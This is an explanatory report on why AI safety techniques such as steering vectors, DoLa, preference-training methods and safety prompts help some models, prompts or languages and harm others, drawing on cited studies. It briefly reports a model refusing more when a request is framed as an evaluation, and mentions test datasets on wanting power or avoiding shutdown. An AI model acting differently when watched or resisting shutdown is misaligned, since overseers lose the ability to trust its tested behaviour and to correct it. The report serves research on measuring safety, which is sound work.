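# Evaluating AI safety techniques whose effects vary across models and contexts

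## What does it mean for a safety technique's effect to vary?

An AI safety technique is a training method, runtime intervention or analysis tool meant to make a model's behaviour safer or easier to check. Most of the research concerns large language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and produce a reply. Researchers often report a technique's benefit as one number, such as the increase in the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. This can mislead, because the same technique may help one model, leave another unchanged and make a third worse. Its effect on a single model may also vary with the prompt or the language. *Alignment Backfire* (Fukui, 2026) reports safety interventions whose effect reverses between languages in systems where several models interact.

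In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the weights of the model being trained to make replies of the preferred kind more likely.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction that an operator adds to these activations, without changing the model's weights, to push its behaviour one way, for instance towards refusing.

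A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. People can interpret some of these components. For example, an auditor may notice one that becomes active whenever the text concerns deception. Using the autoencoder only for inspection does not change the model's replies.

### Effects, averages and reversals

The usual definition of an effect comes from statistics and medicine. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Hernán and Robins, introduces it with Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have been alive that day without the transplant, then the transplant caused his death. The definition compares two outcomes for the same patient, one with the treatment and one without, which statisticians call his potential outcomes.

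Write Y(1) for the outcome with a technique and Y(0) for the outcome without it, all else held equal. The effect on unit i is then

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

The unit of study for a safety technique is a combination of model, prompt and setting, just as the unit in a drug trial is a person. The setting is the conditions under which the model runs: the language, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the available tools, and whether the run is a test or real use. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates why the setting must be included. In its experiments, with 840 trials per model, presenting a request as part of an evaluation rather than neutrally raised the odds of refusal by about 60% in an instruction-tuned model. The estimated change was zero in a base model, which lacks instruction tuning.

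Sometimes the unit has to be larger still. If we evaluate a sparse autoencoder by comparing the share of planted faults an auditor finds with and without it, the unit must include the auditor. When several models interact, treating one can also change the outcomes of others, which Hernán and Robins call interference. The effect on any one model is then undefined unless we specify which treatments the others received.

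The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a stated set of N units:

average effect = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

In an invented example, two models each receive the same 100 dangerous requests. Model A refuses 60 of them without the technique and 80 with it, an effect of +20. Model B refuses 70 without it and 50 with it, an effect of −20. The average effect is zero, but a reader who concluded from this that the technique does nothing would be wrong about both models. The average also depends on which models are tested. With three models like A and one like B, the same technique has an average effect of +10.

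Hernán and Robins work through a larger example, the twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect on mortality is zero. Yet the transplant kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. Hernán and Robins invented the data, so they know both outcomes for each person. A randomised trial would show only that half of each group died, which is also what it would show if the treatment affected nobody.

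A conditional average effect shows some of this variation by averaging within a subgroup, such as one language or one family of models. It is written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the expected effect among units whose characteristic X has the value x. When the table is split by sex, the transplant raises deaths among the ten women from four to six and lowers deaths among the ten men from six to four. Going by these averages, a woman in this family should decline the transplant and a man should accept it. But the transplant would still kill three of the men and save one of the women, because conditioning on a characteristic removes only the variation associated with that characteristic.

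The choice of subgroup depends on whose outcome is at stake. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers subgroups of the users whose judgements are used in preference training. A model tuned to average preferences may give poor replies to some groups of users, so the paper recommends examining subgroup effects as well as the average.

A sign reversal occurs when a technique that improves an outcome in some cases makes the same outcome worse in others. This matters more than a difference in size. If a technique adds 5 refusals of dangerous requests in one model and 25 in another, a developer who accepts its drawbacks would use it in both. If it adds 20 in one and removes 20 in the other, the developer should use it only in the first. The comparison must use the same outcome throughout. A steering vector that increases refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests has not reversed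 its sign, because these are two separate outcomes that developers have to weigh against each other.

### How a language model differs from a patient

Zeus either receives the heart transplant or does not, so one of his two outcomes is never observed. For this reason, EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a political science research network, describes individual effects as unknowable and uses averages instead. With a steering vector, an operator can observe both outcomes by running a prompt with the vector on, then running the same prompt on the same model with it off.

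Economists have noticed the same advantage. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT answers as a simulated survey respondent, once with information about economic conditions in the prompt and once without, and the difference between the two answers is the information's effect on that respondent. This effect is still a difference between two potential outcomes, even though both are available, so the paper goes too far in concluding that such an analysis need not rely on the potential outcomes framework. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses language models to generate data in which both outcomes are known, as a benchmark for statistical methods that estimate individual and conditional average effects.

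A language model usually draws its reply at random from a range of possible ones, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. A technique's effect on a prompt is therefore the difference between two probabilities, one with the technique and one without. Researchers estimate it by running the prompt many times in each condition. With 100 runs per condition and refusal rates near one half, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

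Repeated sampling also doesn't show what a particular output would have been without the technique. Suppose a model with a steering vector has produced one harmful reply, and an investigator wants to know what that reply would have been without the vector. Running the model again without the vector also changes the random values used in sampling, so a different reply may not be due to the vector. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a method that infers which random values could have produced the observed text, then applies those values to the altered model. In trials on models including GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, even narrowly targeted changes to a model's parameters altered the text more broadly than intended.

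Safety techniques, like medical treatments, come in different versions, and rerunning an experiment does not remove this ambiguity. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus would survive a heart transplant if Asclepios operated but die if Hygieia did, so "the effect of a heart transplant" has no definite value until someone names the surgeon. The problem is especially acute with prompts, because an experimenter who wants to change a single fact, such as a patient's gender, can word the change in many ways. *Compared to What?* (2026) takes three remedies from epidemiology. Researchers can specify the change so closely that the remaining differences no longer matter, or vary the wording and show that the effect stays stable. If neither works, they can state the conditions under which an average effect over wordings is still meaningful. That average can hide a reversal of the effect under some wordings,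 just as an average over models can hide a reversal in some models.

Preference training can't be switched off in a trained model, so measuring its effect means comparing two models, one with the training and one without. A developer who kept both can run them on identical prompts, but this measures the effect of only one training run. Another run of the same recipe, with the examples in a different order, would give a somewhat different model, so estimating the effect of the method itself takes several runs, each of which adds to the cost. The two models must also match in every other respect. Outside researchers often have only a base model and a finished product, separated by several training steps, and cannot tell which step made the difference.

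Decisions about a safety technique often concern a future model, which researchers cannot yet test. EGAP distinguishes the average effect among the units studied from the average effect in the wider population, and notes that the two agree in expectation when the sample is large, random and from a well-defined population. Researchers cannot randomly sample models that do not exist yet, so a claim about the next model has to rest on reasons for thinking it is similar to present models in the respects that matter.

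### Three questions about one technique

Suppose the technique applied to the invented models is a steering vector. Evidence about its average effect shows how much it changes refusals across a stated set of models, prompts and settings. To get this evidence, a team runs every combination with and without the vector and reports the mean change, ideally with a measure of how much the effects vary beyond sampling noise. Someone setting one rule for many models needs this average, but it doesn't explain why the vector harmed model B or show whether a third model would respond like A or like B.

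Explaining B's decline requires case-level mechanistic analysis, which looks for the internal causes of a behaviour in one model or one response and tests them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this work to neuroscience. Researchers intervene on parts of the network and on patterns of activation to learn which of them produce a given capacity, because a record of inputs and outputs does not reveal the mechanism. The vector may also weaken whatever B uses to recognise a dangerous request. This hypothesis could be tested in B, and it would suggest what to look for in the third model. Fukui's experiments lacked this kind of analysis. Checks on whether the safety instructions had worked as intended failed in all three models, and Fukui calls the causal path from instruction to behaviour opaque.

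Both kinds of evidence depend on a decision about what counts as a refusal. A reply may open with an apology and then supply most of the dangerous instructions. Another may decline in general terms without giving a frightened user the emergency number they needed. An interpretive approach is a disciplined reading of behaviour in its context to establish what it means or what it is an instance of. Even quantitative work involves this kind of reading. The regression in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* uses the labels "refusal" and "harmful compliance", which a judge had assigned to each reply. If the labels are wrong in the same way throughout, more trials will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

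### General laws and single cases

The distinction between averages and cases long predates language models. In his 1894 rectoral address at the University of Strasbourg, *Geschichte und Naturwissenschaft* ("History and Natural Science"), the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband sorted the sciences by the knowledge they seek, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains. His contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey had instead separated the natural from the human sciences by whether they draw on outer or inner experience. For Windelband, nomothetic sciences look for general laws, which describe "what always is", and treat the single case as an example of a type. Idiographic sciences try to portray a particular thing or event, "what once was", in its individuality.

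Windelband held that a researcher can study the same object in either way, depending on the purpose of the inquiry, and that the study of a single case relies on general causal knowledge from elsewhere. He also held that values guide the study of a case, since the historian has to select which facts matter. Similarly, an auditor who calls one odd reply among a model's thousands a warning sign is partly making a judgement about what is worth worrying about.

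Psychologists took up the two terms and blurred them. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, trace the change through William Stern, who brought the distinction into the study of personality in 1911, and Gordon Allport, who popularised it in English from 1937. "Nomothetic" came to mean both a law that holds for every person and a pattern in a population as a whole. Phan and colleagues argue that statistics about differences between people can yield laws about each person only under very strict conditions, which psychological phenomena virtually never meet. Similarly, the average effect across our two invented models is zero, although neither model has an effect of zero. An average over forty models would also describe the group, and we would need evidence about how much the effects differ before applying it to any one model.

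Goree's 2023 blog post *Is Deep Learning Research Becoming More Idiographic?* observes that many academics who once studied learning algorithms in general now study the properties of individual models such as ChatGPT, and likens their work to the idiographic disciplines, which study single cases. He explains the shift largely by practical obstacles. Most universities can't build models this large, companies keep them closed, and undocumented changes make it hard to establish anything general about them. But studying a single model is not quite enough to make research idiographic in Windelband's sense, because his distinction depends on the aim of the research. Someone who analyses one model to learn how such networks refuse requests in general is still looking for a law, even with a sample of one.

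The objection doesn't undermine Goree's practical proposal. He asks developers to release stable "digital editions" of their models for scholars, with the full training data, the weights and the activations for each run, so that others can examine and explain individual interactions. Stable editions would let researchers return to the same model, as historians can return to the same document. Without them, a company may replace a commercial model within a month of the reply a researcher wants to explain.

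## How much do effects vary between prompts and between models?

Steering vectors are useful for studying variation between prompts because researchers have compared replies with and without them on thousands of prompts, though on only a few models. Studies of related techniques cover many more models, and some of those techniques help one model and harm another.

### How researchers compute and score a steering vector

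The main reliability studies use a recipe called contrastive activation addition. A researcher collects questions about one behaviour, each with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activations at the answer each time. Subtracting the patient record from the short-sighted record gives an activation difference for that question. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all n questions:

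v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The activations a(x, y) come from one chosen layer, which is one of the successive stages in which the model processes text. Averaging should largely cancel features specific to a single question, leaving a direction associated with the behaviour. To steer the model, an operator adds λv to the activations at the same layer while the model answers a new question. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the behaviour.

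A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a numerical score called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities before it picks the next token. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured a model's leaning towards a behaviour as the gap between two logits:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

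This gap is the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour-matching answer against the other one, so raising m by 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues computed m at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call its slope steerability. A steep upward slope means the vector works as intended, and a downward slope means it has the opposite effect.

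They also looked at the slope for each question separately, which earlier work had not done. A model computes its logits before any random draw, so when a vector's effect differs between two questions, the difference is real and not the sampling noise that comes from counting refusals over repeated runs.

### How many prompts move the wrong way

The 40 datasets in the study cover political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes that matter for safety, such as wanting to acquire power or avoid shutdown. A language model wrote most of the questions. Tan and colleagues worked mainly with two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They built a separate vector for each dataset in each model and tested it on questions they hadn't used to build it.

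For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some datasets split into two clusters of questions, in some cases with one cluster below zero, so the average effect described neither cluster. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets, they got the same layer as before for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain these failures.

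For his master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat, with 500 questions each. He compared m at λ = 1 with m when the vector was off. The vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in some datasets to 50% in others. In the six most steerable datasets, the mean effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how he built the vector, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by roughly 8 to 23. In the six least steerable, the intended answer became less likely for about half of the questions, and the mean effect was negative for some versions of the vector.

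The one-third figure includes tiny shifts, and a model that strongly favours the intended answer can lose some of that margin and still give it, so the share of answers that got worse may be smaller. The scores also come from a choice between two labelled options, whereas a deployed model writes free text. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice and free-text tests generally agreed, but their own analysis relies on multiple choice, as does Braun's. Even so, with this many reversals, a positive average is weak evidence of how a vector will affect the next prompt.

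Part of the variation between questions comes from the answer format. The questions label their options A and B, and in many datasets the options are Yes and No. Although Tan and colleagues randomised which label went with the behaviour, a vector often worked much better for one label than for the other. Yes was generally easier to steer towards than No, while whether A or B was easier depended on the dataset. These labels accounted for a large part of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

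An invented example shows how such a bias can hide reversals behind a positive average. Suppose a vector for power-seeking raises the log-odds of the power-seeking answer by 0.5 and, as a side effect, raises the log-odds of Yes by 1.5. The total effect is +2 when the power-seeking answer is Yes and −1 when it is No. With equal numbers of both, the average effect is +0.5, yet half of the questions move the wrong way. Averaging the effect separately for Yes and No would reveal the problem, but an evaluator would have to think of splitting the data by label. Balancing the dataset does not remove the bias, because these datasets were already balanced. Correcting for a model's baseline tendency to answer Yes does not remove it either, because the bias is in how far the vector moves the answer, not in where the answer starts. Tan and colleagues think models probably have other biases of this kind.

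Steering effects also vary with the text around a question. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as telling the model that humans were or were not watching it. Datasets that steered well under the plain prompt mostly still did so under the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen (1 means two orderings match and −1 means one reverses the other). But the effects were smaller on average, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to carry over less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts, although this link was fairly weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is awkward for safety work, because the usual reason to steer a model is to get behaviour it does not already show.

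### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in the two models was 0.769 under the plain prompt and 0.586 under the altered prompts. Additional tests with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b gave high correlations for every pair of models. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. Squaring the rank correlation between Llama and Qwen gives the share of variation in one model's ranking that the other's accounts for, which is about 59% under the plain prompt and 34% under the altered ones. "Mostly" is therefore fair for the plain prompt but too strong for the altered prompts.

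The conclusion is also limited because a rank correlation compares the order of the datasets and ignores the size of the effects. If every vector moved Qwen half as far as it moved Llama, the correlation would still be 1. The correlations between the two models were lower for how much effects vary within a dataset, at 0.465 and 0.491. Each dataset also combines a behaviour with a particular set of questions, so a low score may reflect poor questions rather than a behaviour that is hard to steer.

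Braun looked for an explanation in the activation differences that are averaged to make each steering vector. The average represents them well when they point in similar directions, but they largely cancel when they point in many different ones. He measured this agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Datasets in which the individual differences aligned more closely with the steering vector had larger effects and fewer reversals. There was also less cancellation in the most steerable datasets, where a typical activation difference was about twice as long as the average vector, than in the least steerable, where it was more than four times as long.

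His other predictor is how cleanly the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two group means and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

which is the distance between the group means in units of their typical spread. In steerable datasets the two groups formed tight, separate clusters. In the others they overlapped, so no single shift along the line could suit every question. Braun also found that classifiers free to choose another direction could separate the groups even in datasets that steered badly. That alone means little, because a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is the size of the space here.

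Directional agreement and d′ both had statistically significant correlations with steerability, and Braun calls the link strong. Significance alone doesn't establish a strong link, since with 36 datasets a rank correlation of about 0.33 would pass the usual 5% test while accounting for only a tenth of the variation in ranks. Both measures also describe whole datasets, so they can help predict which behaviours will steer badly, but not which prompts the vector will backfire on. Computing them requires only the recordings used to build the vector, with no steered runs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but it uses the same model and datasets, so it isn't independent confirmation.

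Another experiment in the thesis is evidence against the idea that higher directional agreement simply causes better steering. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and some left out the filled-in answer. The instructions and examples raised directional agreement but did not improve steering. All seven kinds had a positive average effect and none clearly beat the others, but steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. This is probably because a shared instruction makes the activation differences similar whether or not the model represents the behaviour uniformly. Braun notes that his findings are correlational, and suggests that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour may produce both directional agreement and successful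 steering.

The seven vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to steer well on the same datasets, but much less consistently on the same questions. The per-question effects of the vector built with five examples even correlated negatively with those of many of the others. One vector may therefore have the opposite of its intended effect on a question where another vector for the same behaviour works as intended. The share of prompts with reversed effects seems to depend mainly on the behaviour, but which prompts these are depends partly on how the vector was built.

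### Results across many models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They studied three techniques that, like steering vectors, change a model's output at run time without retraining. None is contrastive activation addition, and only DoLa targets an outcome relevant to safety, the truthfulness of answers.

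DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. It compares the next-token probabilities implied by the final layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability has grown most. The original results covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and looked for the best settings for each model.

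On the measure of how often a model rates the one true answer highest, DoLa raised accuracy in two models, lowered it in three and left it unchanged, to the nearest point, in five. The largest gain was 6 percentage points, in the original Llama 7B, and the largest loss was 5 points, in Qwen 2 72B. The average change over the ten models is a loss of 0.1 points, which would suggest that DoLa does nothing, much like the zero average for the invented models A and B. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, and Da Silva and colleagues describe the deterioration in two of the three models as slight. However, the three models that lost accuracy had scored highest without DoLa, while the two that gained had started at 26% or below. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would be easy to check in others.

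Results also depended on the test and the scoring. Pythia 6.9B gained 3 points on TruthfulQA but lost 3 on FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy. The original DoLa paper scored answers with numbers that were not proper probabilities, which can favour answers for their length alone. With that scoring, Llama 7B rose from 0.41 to 0.64 on another TruthfulQA measure. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected the scoring, it rose only to 0.52, about half the original gain.

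Researchers suspect that the idea behind DoLa is wrong for most models. When they traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers, both stayed low at first and then jumped at the same layer, so an earlier layer offers little information about which answer is true.

The two remaining techniques, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A researcher gives the model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, extracts a vector from its activations, and inserts that vector when the model processes a new case without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested each model on 11 word tasks and measured how often the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five examples provide. Task vectors reached that threshold in 35% of model-task pairs. Function vectors reached it in 20% with the original settings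 and in 52% after a wider search over vector strength and the number of model components included.

The 52% figure is generous because it is the best score from a large number of combinations. But the jump from 20% suggests that some of the apparent variation between models arises because they need different settings. A team that copies settings from someone else's model may wrongly conclude that the technique doesn't work on their model.

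Da Silva and colleagues could not find the cause of the remaining differences. They suspected a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, which many recent models go through. They tested this on OLMo, an open model with public checkpoints, and found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. They also found no clear pattern related to the number of layers, vocabulary size or other features of the architecture. Differences in training data may be the cause, but this is speculation. The step that turns a base model into an assistant did have an effect, but it tended to improve function vectors and weaken task vectors.

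These results may seem to contradict the finding that steerability belongs mostly to the dataset. Splitting an effect into parts shows why they need not. For model j, behaviour b and prompt p, write

τ(j, b, p) = μ + αⱼ + β_b + γⱼ_b + ε(j, b, p)

where μ is the overall average, αⱼ is the amount by which model j raises or lowers every effect, and β_b is the same for behaviour b. The term γⱼ_b is a departure specific to that model and behaviour together, and ε is what remains for the individual prompt. When Tan and colleagues correlate two models across behaviours, a large β_b pushes the correlation up and a large γⱼ_b pulls it down. The term αⱼ drops out, because adding a constant to every effect in one model leaves the order unchanged. Their result is therefore compatible with steering that works well in one model and hardly at all in the next. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues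 found almost no pattern across models and tasks, apart from poor results in many models when translating out of English. That suggests a large γⱼ_b for function vectors, at least.

### Training methods compared on one model

Developers can choose among several methods of preference training. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four of them:

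- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a separate reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, and adjusts the language model to score well with it.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) does without the reward model and directly widens the gap in probability between preferred and rejected replies.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, not matched pairs.
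- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines a preference term with ordinary imitation of good replies.

No method was best on every objective. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, and PPO and DPO did best on safety. PPO best balanced brevity with proactivity, meaning that the model offers a constructive alternative when it refuses a harmful request. DPO's proactivity generalized best to new data, but its replies were long. A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judged the replies. Janiak and colleagues found that its safety verdicts matched human annotators' in 98.4% of the cases they checked.

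The safety ranking held only partly on new data. The table gives false acceptance rates (the share of harmful requests that a model answered instead of refusing), measured with little randomness in sampling. The safety examples used in training came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The new datasets were BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
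| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

ORPO came last of the four methods on every set. KTO did better than PPO on the familiar data but far worse on both new sets. A developer who compared those two only on the familiar data would have picked KTO, which accepted 37% of the harmful requests in DataAdvisor, while PPO accepted fewer than 1%. Making the sampling more random did not change the order of the four methods on any of the three sets.

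KTO's results look different when we measure its effects against the starting model, which had learned to follow instructions by imitation, without the safety examples. KTO lowered false acceptances by 13 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, 27 on BeaverTails and 54 on DataAdvisor, while PPO lowered them by 11, 40 and 91. All four methods reduced false acceptances on all three sets, so no effect on this outcome reversed sign. The effects were larger on new data because the starting model had more room to improve there. Janiak and colleagues measure generalisation by how far a model's score falls between familiar and new data, which mixes the difficulty of the new data with any weakening of the technique.

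They also tested a method that doesn't train the language model further. It draws 16 replies from the starting model and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest. On DataAdvisor, this method accepted 88.1% of harmful requests, against 0.4% for PPO with the same reward model. Choosing the best of 16 replies cannot help when all 16 are harmful. With more random sampling, which makes the replies more varied, the acceptance rate fell to 73.9%.

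### Which source of variation is largest?

For steering vectors, the largest reported variation is between prompts and between behaviours. Within a single model, effects on individual questions run from strongly positive to negative, and the share of questions on which the effect reverses ranges from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Determining which of these two sources is larger would require splitting the total variance into parts within and between datasets. The evidence that effects vary less between models is weaker, because Tan and colleagues relied mainly on two models, and their rank correlations cannot show whether a technique is uniformly weaker in one of them.

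DoLa's effect was positive in some models and negative in others. Da Silva and colleagues did not test contrastive steering vectors, so their results don't show how much the effects of those vectors would vary across the same models. For preference training, both the method and the test data made a large difference. False acceptances on DataAdvisor ranged from 0.4% to 50.1% across the four methods, and KTO's rate rose from 4.5% to 37.1% between test sets. Janiak and colleagues trained every version from LLaMA-7B, so their comparison doesn't show how results vary between base models. PPO's advantage over KTO on new data could be larger, smaller or reversed in another model family.

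## How much do effects change with language, task and deployment?

A developer who has measured a technique's effect in English still has to decide whether to use it for people who write in Japanese or Arabic, and for tasks longer than any tested. Fukui makes the most dramatic claim about language, reporting experiments in which the same safety instructions made groups of models behave better in English and worse in Japanese.

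### A safety prompt in sixteen languages

Fukui calls the technique "alignment", which usually refers to training, but the experiments did not change the models' weights. The technique is a prompt of about 200 tokens, always in English, placed before an agent's other instructions. It tells the agent to decline anything that degrades or coerces people and to check every reply against six principles before sending it. Agents without the prompt still had their developer's safety training, so the experiments measure the effect of adding instructions to that training.

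In each run, ten copies of one model play different characters shut in a residential facility under an authority figure. They talk for 15 turns while the demands on them escalate to sexual coercion, punishment and expulsion. Because the agents respond to one another, Fukui scores the group's conversation as a whole, using an index built for the purpose:

collective pathology index = z(private thought) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

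Each term is the share of utterances of that kind, with z indicating that it is expressed in standard deviations above or below an average. A program finds sexual and protective content by keyword and counts any text that an agent puts in brackets or between asterisks as private thought. A higher index is meant to indicate a worse outcome.

The first of four studies used Llama 3.3 70B and varied the share of agents with the safety prompt from none to all, with 15 runs per condition. The average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. The standardised effect (the difference in means divided by the typical spread between runs) was −1.84 in English, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.24 to −1.06, and +0.77 in Japanese, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.92 that only just excludes zero.

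The first of Fukui's four studies was not preregistered (its hypotheses were not publicly recorded before the data were collected), although the abstract says all four were. Fukui began it with four hypotheses from a pilot, confirmed none of them, and found the reversal unexpectedly. The third study repeated the comparison with new runs. The English effect was again large (−2.72), but the Japanese effect shrank to +0.53, which is too small to distinguish clearly from zero with 15 runs per condition.

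The second study extended the comparison to 16 languages, with 1,174 of the project's 1,584 runs, all on Llama. The index rose in eight languages:

| Language | Index, no agents with prompt | Index, all agents with prompt | Rise from these averages | Rise stated by Fukui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.55 | −0.10 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| Chinese | −1.30 | −0.97 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
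| Dutch | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.87 |
| Korean | −3.02 | −2.85 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Arabic | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Thai | 2.48 | 2.53 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Italian | −0.37 | −0.36 | 0.01 | 1.52 |

Fukui defines the rise as the difference between the two averages, so the last two columns should agree. In most rows they are far apart, and Fukui gives no explanation. The directions match in all 16 languages, but the rises calculated from the averages are small. The index fell in English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, German, Turkish, Portuguese and Swedish, by 0.13 to 1.04.

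Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell, so the complete separation Fukui reports between the eight rising and eight falling languages was guaranteed. A fairer check uses the runs done after the sorting, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of agents had the prompt. Between 30% and 70%, the index moved in the expected direction in 12 of the 16 languages. If each direction were a coin toss, at least 12 matches would occur about 4% of the time, so there is probably some real variation between languages. Fukui's regression found a clear downward slope in the falling group and no significant slope in the rising group, so for the rising languages as a group, the evidence of a missing benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm.

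### What made the index rise

Splitting the index into its parts changes the picture further. These are the average changes in each part, in standard deviations, when all agents had the prompt:

| Languages | Private thought | Sexual content | Protective speech | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight where the index rose | +0.50 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Eight where it fell | −0.06 | −0.20 | +0.27 | −0.53 |

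In both groups, the agents produced less sexual content and more protective speech, as intended. The index rose in the first group only because agents wrote more text in brackets or between asterisks, which is scored as private thought. Fukui treats this as withdrawal from the group, by analogy with a therapy patient who stops contributing. The text could equally be a character thinking before objecting, or a convention of written role-play. Fukui recalculated the index with 27 sets of weights and found the same split each time, but none of the sets gave private thought a weight of zero. With a weight of zero, the index would have fallen in both groups, by 0.31 and 0.48.

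A second index has the same weakness. Fukui reports that "dissociation", which is meant to measure a gap between what agents say and do, increased in 15 of the 16 languages. The formula adds private thought and protective speech and subtracts sexual content. A prompt that increases protective speech and reduces sexual content, as intended, will therefore raise the dissociation score even if private thought stays the same.

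In the third study, Fukui tried to correct the Japanese result by telling agents to address people by name instead of appealing to the group, but the index did not fall. In a follow-up, the only English condition scored exactly zero on both indices. Z-scores computed within a single condition average zero whatever the agents do, so these scores don't support Fukui's interpretation that the new instruction was neither harmful nor beneficial in English.

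The fourth study tested whether the reversal appears in other models, with ten runs per condition:

| Model | Effect in English | Effect in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (first study) | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The index fell in both languages in both new models, but only GPT-4o-mini's fall in English was statistically significant. Fukui therefore describes the Japanese reversal as specific to Llama.

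The new results are hard to interpret because the prompt failed a manipulation check. Fukui required the prompt to increase protective vocabulary by at least 20%, as evidence that it was working as intended. It did not do so for either new model in either language, and in GPT-4o-mini's Japanese runs this vocabulary fell by 26%. For Llama, Fukui's main text gives increases of 63% in Japanese and 141% in English, but the supplementary table gives 2% and 28%. If the table is right, the check also failed for Llama in Japanese, the one condition where the first study found a reversal.

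Fukui acknowledges another confound in the comparison between languages. The safety prompt stayed in English, so Japanese-speaking agents had to follow instructions in a different language from their conversation. Testing the same prompt in Japanese would have shown whether this mismatch was responsible for the difference, but Fukui didn't do this. Claude, another language model, translated the scenarios and word lists, and no native speakers reviewed them.

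Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and the sole author, devised the index and ran every simulation, using Claude to help with analysis and writing. The figures contain discrepancies, so someone else should recompute the results from the conversation logs, which Fukui has released. The improvement in English is the best-supported finding, since it appeared in all three Llama studies and in GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for the sign reversal comes from one model and, in the 16-language data, depends on counting private thought as harm.

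### What safety training costs in usefulness

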